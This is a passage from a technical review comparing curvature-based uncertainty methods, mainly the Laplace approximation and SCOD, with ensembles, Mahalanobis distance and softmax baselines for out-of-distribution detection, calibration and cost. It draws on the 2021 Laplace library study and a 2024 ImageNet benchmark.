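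A feature vector of length 10 with probabilities of 90% and 10% scores $100 \times 0.18 = 18$, the same as a feature vector of length 6 with probabilities of 50% and 50%. A weak signal in one factor of the product can therefore mask a strong signal in the other. Nguyen and colleagues analyse the product's limitations and develop a score that adds the signals instead, which they describe as competitive.

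SCOD also reduces to this trace, up to a constant factor, when the training curvature is removed. It computes $\mathrm{Tr}(F_x \Sigma)$, which equals $\mathrm{Tr}(F_x)/\tau$ if $\Sigma = I/\tau$.

### Curvature beyond the last layer

ICLA's results cover only the last layer, where training curvature has the least room to help. A ResNet-18 has only 512 final features, so tens of thousands of training images can constrain many of the directions that matter for its predictions. Feature collapse also limits every last-layer method. ICLA does not test the millions of flat directions in the earlier layers, and FOLD does not use them either.

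Some evidence from whole-network detectors favours training curvature. Keeping more training directions usually improved detection in the experiments of Sharma and colleagues and of Miani and colleagues. Local ensembles did well on tabular data designed to leave specific weights undetermined.

These results show that training curvature can improve a gradient-based score, but not that the improved score beats normalized MSP on a standard image classifier. A direct test would use the same ResNet-18 networks to compare SCOD with no training directions, SCOD with increasing numbers of them, and MSP with partially normalized features. Comparing the SCOD versions would isolate the effect of training curvature, and comparing them with MSP would show whether the extra computation improves detection. Neither the ICLA paper nor the FOLD paper includes this test.

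## Accuracy and cost compared with other detectors

Two broad studies compare last-layer Laplace with methods that do not use curvature, such as ensembles, dropout and distances between feature vectors. The developers of a Laplace software library ran the first in 2021, and the second is a 2024 benchmark that proposes no method of its own. In both, Laplace clearly improved calibration, but other methods were better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

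### The 2021 comparison

Daxberger and colleagues wanted to dispel the impression that the Laplace approximation was slow, hard to implement and less accurate than newer methods. In their comparison of variants, the last-layer version usually did better than a Gaussian over all the weights when applied to a trained network, because it underfitted less. Their library therefore applies the approximation to the last layer by default, using K-FAC, choosing the prior precision by the evidence, and computing class probabilities with the probit approximation. A second version, LA*, uses the full empirical Fisher matrix of the last layer.

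They then tested both versions against four alternatives:

- a deep ensemble of five networks
- variational Bayes, which learns a mean and a variance for every weight during training
- CSGHMC, which collects 12 networks in one training run with an approximate form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo
- SWAG, which continues training for 40 epochs, fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through, and samples 30 networks from it.

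The table gives AUROC for a WideResNet-16-4, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The confidence column shows the mean over the three OOD sets.

| Method | SVHN | LSUN | CIFAR-100 | Confidence on OOD images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 91.8 ± 1.2% | 94.5 ± 0.2% | 90.1 ± 0.1% | 76.1% | 11 MB |
| Deep ensemble | 95.4 ± 0.2% | 95.3 ± 0.1% | 91.4 ± 0.1% | 65.4% | 55 MB |
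| Variational Bayes | 88.5 ± 0.4% | 91.9 ± 0.4% | 84.9 ± 0.1% | 58.8% | 22 MB |
| CSGHMC | 91.2 ± 0.3% | 92.6 ± 0.3% | 87.9 ± 0.1% | 69.4% | 132 MB |
| SWAG | 91.6 ± 1.3% | 94.0 ± 0.7% | 88.2 ± 0.5% | 68.1% | 440 MB |
| Laplace, default | 92.0 ± 1.2% | 94.6 ± 0.2% | 90.1 ± 0.1% | 69.0% | 12 MB |
| LA* | 91.9 ± 1.3% | 95.0 ± 0.2% | 90.2 ± 0.1% | 55.7% | not reported |

The Laplace approximation barely changed detection. The default version gained at most 0.2 percentage points over the trained network alone, and LA* gained at most 0.5. The ensemble gained 3.6 points on SVHN, the far-OOD set, and 1.3 on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set.

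Laplace reduced confidence on OOD images, which the paper counts as an improvement in itself. But variational Bayes also reduced it, to 58.8%, and had the lowest AUROC on all three sets. Lowering confidence on every image makes the network less overconfident but doesn't make OOD images easier to detect.

The results were similar for a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. The average AUROC was 96.5% for the network alone, 97.5% for the ensemble, 96.2% for default Laplace and 96.4% for LA*. SWAG reached 96.5%, so the paper's claim that both Laplace versions detected OOD inputs better than SWAG holds only for CIFAR-10.

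The comparison is slightly biased towards LA*, because Daxberger and colleagues chose it as the variant most robust to distribution shift after comparing variants on the same three OOD sets used in the table. Even so, LA* was only 0.3 points better on average than the network alone.

The comparison omits dropout, partly because another group had reported an AUROC of 81.9% for it on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 91.9% for last-layer Laplace. That gap is not evidence against dropout, because the other group used a different network, and the WideResNet in this comparison reaches 91.8% with neither dropout nor Laplace.

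One of the smaller experiments is more encouraging for curvature. Daxberger and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST with three random seeds, using the evidence to tune the prior during training. They did this with three forms of the curvature matrix:

| Curvature matrix | Test accuracy | AUROC | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 89.4% | 83.2 ± 1.1% | 29.5 s |
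| K-FAC | 89.9% | 83.6 ± 0.4% | 30.6 s |
| Full | 89.8% | 87.6 ± 0.3% | 62.8 s |

The paper concludes that K-FAC performs about as well as the full matrix, which is true of accuracy, but the full matrix was four points better at detecting OOD images. K-FAC ignores relations between layers, so those relations may contain useful information about unfamiliar inputs. The experiment cannot establish this because the curvature matrix also affected training, so the three rows describe different trained networks. The experiment also has no softmax baseline.

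### Calibration under realistic shifts

Daxberger and colleagues also tested last-layer Laplace on five data sets from WILDS, a collection in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice:

- tissue slides with and without tumours, from different hospitals (10 training runs)
- satellite images of land use, from different years and regions (3 runs)
- online comments to be classified as toxic or not, about different demographic groups (5 runs)
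- product reviews by different customers (3 runs)
- satellite images used to estimate household wealth, from different countries (5 runs).

The first four are classification tasks and the last is a regression task. The networks were DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 for images, and DistilBERT, a small language model, for text. All tuning used in-distribution validation data.

The Laplace approximation gave much better calibrated predictions than the trained network alone, especially on the shifted data. Its predictions were about as well calibrated as those of an ensemble and, on the classification tasks, those of temperature scaling. Temperature scaling learns a single number and needs no curvature, so the Gaussian over weights added little on these tasks beyond what this simpler method achieved. The ensembles may have been unusual, because they combined published networks trained with different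 methods.

These experiments measured calibration and likelihood, not detection.

### A benchmark on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods and tested them on thirteen tasks. They used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K and a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds each. The project took about a year and a half of computing time on a single graphics card. They again used the last-layer version of Laplace with K-FAC, but chose the prior on validation data instead of by marginal likelihood.

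The OOD images are ordinary test images with added corruptions such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The main test uses the second level, which lowers the network's accuracy by 27%. Under OpenOOD's rule, these images would count as ID because they still show classes the network learned. A method may therefore do well on corrupted images but badly on new classes, or the reverse.

Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC at severity two, but it was also the only method whose tuning data included OOD examples, and those were corruptions of the same severity. At severity three, deep ensembles and shallow ensembles (single networks with several output layers) overtook it. At severities four and five, it fell below the ordinary softmax baseline, even though stronger corruptions are easier to detect and every other method kept improving. A detector tuned on corruptions of one severity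 can evidently lose its advantage when the same corruptions become stronger.

On this task, the shallow ensemble outperformed Laplace and every other method that produces a distribution over predictions.

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), which estimates how common an input's features were in the training data, had the lowest AUROC, 67.5%. But Gillis and Trappenberg place DDU and similar methods in the top tier for OOD detection and say they require little computation. The two assessments may concern different tasks, since blurring an image or adding noise doesn't necessarily move it to a part of feature space where training images are rare.

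Mucsányi and colleagues computed up to fourteen scores from each method's distribution over predictions and reported the best one. Other scores often detected OOD images better than measures of disagreement between samples, such as mutual information. The shallow ensemble lost its entire advantage over the softmax baseline when mutual information replaced its best score.

Mutual information also failed to isolate epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, its rank correlation with the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that allow the comparison, where 1 means that both rank the images identically. Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this effect explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

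Another experiment, on CIFAR-10, shows the problem for Laplace. When the training set grew from 10% of the images to all of them, Laplace's average mutual information fell from 0.181 to 0.070, as it should. But its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which should have stayed the same, also fell, from 0.272 to 0.107. Both ended at 39% of their starting values. For the deep ensemble, the epistemic estimate fell to 23% of its starting value and the aleatoric estimate to 36%, so the ensemble separated the two somewhat better.

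Distances between features offer another way to separate unfamiliarity from ambiguity. Mahalanobis distance was almost unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image's label, and its rank correlation with the softmax baseline's uncertainty was only 0.15. Using Mahalanobis distance for unfamiliarity and softmax uncertainty for ambiguity may work better than splitting one distribution into two parts.

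Neither comparison includes nearest neighbours or the energy score, $\log \sum_c e^{f_c}$, which is computed directly from the logits $f_c$ and is usually higher on familiar inputs. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, nearest neighbours had a higher AUROC than last-layer Laplace with the GGN, though the two methods may have been tested on different networks.

### Why Laplace ran slowly on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues could not use the linearized prediction because their software would have needed about 450 gigabytes of GPU memory. They sampled weights instead, which should not cause underfitting for the last layer.

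The memory problem comes from the implementation, not the method. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features and 1,000 outputs, so its last layer has about two million weights, and the Jacobian for one image has about two billion entries. Storing them takes 8 gigabytes, so 55 images would fill 450 gigabytes. But almost all of the entries are zero, and the rest are copies of the 2,048 features.

K-FAC makes it possible to skip the Jacobian altogether. Let $q_j$ and $u_j$ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the factor for the layer's inputs, and $r_i$ and $v_i$ those of the factor for its outputs. The covariance of the logits is then

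$$\sum_i v_i v_i^\top \sum_j \frac{(u_j^\top \phi(x))^2}{q_j r_i + \tau}.$$

Finding the variance of every logit this way takes about seven million multiplications per image, compared with about four billion for a forward pass through a ResNet-50.

### What each detector costs

The next table compares the methods' computational requirements for a network with $P$ weights, $H$ final features and $C$ outputs, trained on $N$ examples. Each method keeps $k$ curvature directions, and sketched Lanczos compresses vectors to length $s$. "Passes over data" counts passes over the training set after ordinary training.

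The last column gives running time as a multiple of the time for the network alone, first on CIFAR-10 and then on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues measured these times, except those for SCOD, which come from Sharma and colleagues. A dash means that neither source gives a time.

| Method | Training runs | Passes over data | Extra numbers stored | Extra passes per test input | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
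| Softmax confidence, energy | 1 | 0 | 0 | None | 1× / 1× |
| Shallow ensemble | 1 | 0 | About $HC$ per extra output layer | None | 1.0× / 1.1× |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 1 | 1 | $H^2 + HC$ | None | – |
| Mahalanobis, several layers, altered inputs | 1 | At least 1 | As above, for each layer | 1 forward and 1 backward per layer | 12× / 25× |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 1 | $NH$ | None, but up to $N$ comparisons | – |
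| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 0 | $4P$ | 4 forward | 5.5× / 7.9× |
| Dropout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 forward per sample | 32× / 35× |
| SWAG, 30 samples | 1 | About 40, as further training | About $40P$ | About 30 forward | 51× / 47× |
| Last-layer Laplace, K-FAC | 1 | 1 | $H^2 + C^2$ | None | 1.1× / 6.4× |
| Linearized Laplace, K-FAC, all layers | 1 | 1 | About $8P$ for a ResNet-18 | $C$ backward | – |
| SCOD | 1 | 1 | $kP$, and $(6k+4)P$ during setup | $C$ backward | 5× to 13× |
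| Local ensembles | 1 | About $k$ | $kP$ | $C$ backward | – |
| Sketched Lanczos | 1 | About $k$ | $ks + P$ | $C$ backward | – |

The measured times are approximate. The benchmark's text and captions are inconsistent about whether the times are per batch or per epoch, but the CIFAR-10 network took 0.06 seconds, far too short for an epoch. For Laplace, Mahalanobis and deep ensembles, the times may also include setup. Temperature scaling only divides the logits by a constant, yet it appears 25% slower than the network alone on ImageNet, so differences of that size are probably noise.

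Daxberger and colleagues found a similar order of running times on their smaller network. Ensembles, variational Bayes and CSGHMC took between two and five times as long as a single network. SWAG nearly doubled the training time and made predictions more than ten times slower. Default Laplace added almost no time to training or prediction, and sampling the logits instead of using the probit approximation made it only about 20% slower.

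The default version has the memory advantage, but LA* does not. The WideResNet's last layer has 2,570 weights including biases, so the full covariance of LA* would take about 26 megabytes, more than twice the size of the network.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace and single-layer Mahalanobis each need about 1 megabyte of storage beyond the network itself. Nearest neighbours needs 102 megabytes if it keeps the features of all 50,000 training images, and an ensemble with four more networks needs about 180 megabytes.

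The running time of whole-network curvature methods depends mostly on the number of network outputs. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so with one output, computing a gradient-based score makes prediction take roughly three times as long. With a thousand outputs, prediction could take two thousand times as long, unless an implementation processes the outputs together or uses only a sample of them.

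### Detection, error prediction and calibration

A detector that is good at identifying unfamiliar images may still be poor at identifying the network's mistakes. Mahalanobis distance was the best detector of unfamiliar images in the ImageNet benchmark, but it barely separated correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images. The network often gets a familiar image wrong because the image is ambiguous, and an ambiguous image can still have ordinary features.

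Laplace was only as good as the softmax baseline at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones, as measured by AUROC, but its expected calibration error was far lower. Temperature scaling showed the same pattern. Calibration can improve without AUROC improving because calibration depends on the size of the probabilities, whereas AUROC depends only on their order.

Most of the other methods also predicted errors about as well as the baseline, with an AUROC within 1.4 percentage points of it. Two methods that train the network to output a distribution over class probabilities did considerably better, but had lower classification accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared when they required similar accuracy.

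On ImageNet, uncertainty scores separated correct from incorrect answers almost as well at the highest corruption severity as on clean images, even though the network's accuracy was below 25% at that severity. A system that withholds its most uncertain answers could therefore remain useful under such shifts even with a mediocre OOD detector. On CIFAR-10, however, the scores became worse at predicting errors as accuracy fell.

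Results on small data sets are generally a poor guide to results on large ones. Across combinations of method and score, the rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results was 0.37 for OOD detection, 0.52 for error prediction and 0.61 for calibration. Most tests of curvature-based detectors use CIFAR-10 or smaller data sets, so their rankings may not hold on larger ones.

In the 2021 comparison, whether an OOD set was near or far affected the size of the gaps between methods more than their order. On both SVHN and CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble ranked first, variational Bayes ranked last, and Laplace ranked next to the network used alone.

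### Regression

A regression network that outputs a single number has no softmax probabilities, so the baseline that needs the least computation is unavailable. Training the network to predict its own noise level as well would give an estimate of mainly aleatoric uncertainty. This leaves fewer alternatives to curvature-based estimates, which also need less computation for one output than for several.

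The best results for whole-network curvature, those of SCOD and local ensembles, come from regression. The SCOD experiments did not include a detector based on distances between features, although these distances are easy to compute for a regression network too.

For last-layer Laplace, the comparison would be almost empty. With squared error, one output and a noise variance of 1, its variance is

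$$\phi(x)^\top \Big(\sum_n \phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top + \tau I\Big)^{-1} \phi(x).$$

In regression, the last-layer curvature estimate of uncertainty depends on neither the labels nor the last layer's weights. It is close to a Mahalanobis distance, but measured from zero instead of from the average feature vector. A curvature-based estimate can therefore differ substantially from a feature distance only if it includes earlier layers.

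Mucsányi and colleagues tested only classification, because they needed several human labels per image to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The 2021 paper includes a regression task, wealth estimation, but uses it to measure calibration. So neither study compares OOD detectors on a large regression problem.

### Inputs crafted to fool the detector

Unlike blur and noise, an attacker can adapt to the detector. Neither Daxberger and colleagues nor Mucsányi and colleagues tested images deliberately altered to receive a low uncertainty score. Ritter and colleagues tested simple adversarial attacks in their 2018 K-FAC paper, but a network that resists attacks on its predicted class may not resist attacks on its uncertainty score.

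The formulas imply that if an attacker alters a picture of a pizza until its final features match those of an ordinary cat photograph, the softmax probabilities, the energy score, last-layer Laplace, and any distance computed from those features will be the same for both pictures. Combining these detectors would not help, because they would all fail together.

A score based on the gradients of all layers also depends on earlier activations, so it may still detect an unfamiliar input whose final features match those of the training data. But a ReLU unit that is switched off has no gradient, which can make the score miss unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the network $f(x) = c \cdot \mathrm{relu}(a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2)$ again has $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 0$ and $c = 1$, with training inputs at $(1,0)$ and a prior precision of 1. At $(0.01, 1)$ the unit is on, the output depends on the undetermined weight $a_2$,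 and the linearized variance is about 1. At $(-0.01, 1)$, only 0.02 away, the unit is off, so every derivative and the variance are zero, and an unfamiliar input looks completely certain.

Sampling would still reveal the problem in this example, because about half of the plausible values of $a_2$ switch the unit back on. In a large network, an attacker would have to switch off many units at once, and experiments are needed to show how hard that is. To fool a deep ensemble, the attacker would have to find one image that works on several separately trained networks.

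SCOD is also vulnerable to attacks that raise a binary classifier's confidence, because the SCOD score shrinks as confidence increases. Altering an input to raise the predicted probability from 80% to 99.9% lowers the score by a factor of 160, unless the variance of the logit also rises.

### When curvature is the reasonable choice

Whole-network curvature makes most sense for a regression network that is already in use, has one or a few outputs, and would take too long to train five times. SCOD has good results on problems of this kind. A feature distance is worth trying first because it takes less computation, but it may miss inputs whose final features look ordinary. Detecting those inputs could justify computing the gradients of earlier layers.

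Curvature also suits tabular or scientific data in which some measurements always occurred together during training but may later vary separately.

Last-layer Laplace is a sensible choice for a classifier that needs better calibrated probabilities but cannot be retrained. It adds little computation when the implementation avoids the full Jacobian. For calibration alone, temperature scaling is simpler and did about as well. Laplace is more attractive if the Gaussian over the weights is also useful for something else, such as choosing which examples to label next or learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. On a standard ten-task test of continual learning, Daxberger and colleagues' K-FAC version kept an accuracy of about 96%.

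Maximum softmax probability, preferably with normalised features, is a better starting point than last-layer Laplace for detecting new classes with an ordinary image classifier. It needs no second pass over the training data, and last-layer Laplace has rarely outperformed it by more than a point or two. Maximum softmax probability is also hard to improve on if the aim is only to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. If there is enough compute for five training runs and five forward passes per input, a deep ensemble will probably help more than any last-layer curvature estimate.

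If the likely shift is known in advance, such as a particular camera fault, examples of it can improve detection more than a general measure of uncertainty can. The Mahalanobis results are a reason to test a detector built with those examples on stronger and weaker versions of the fault before relying on it.
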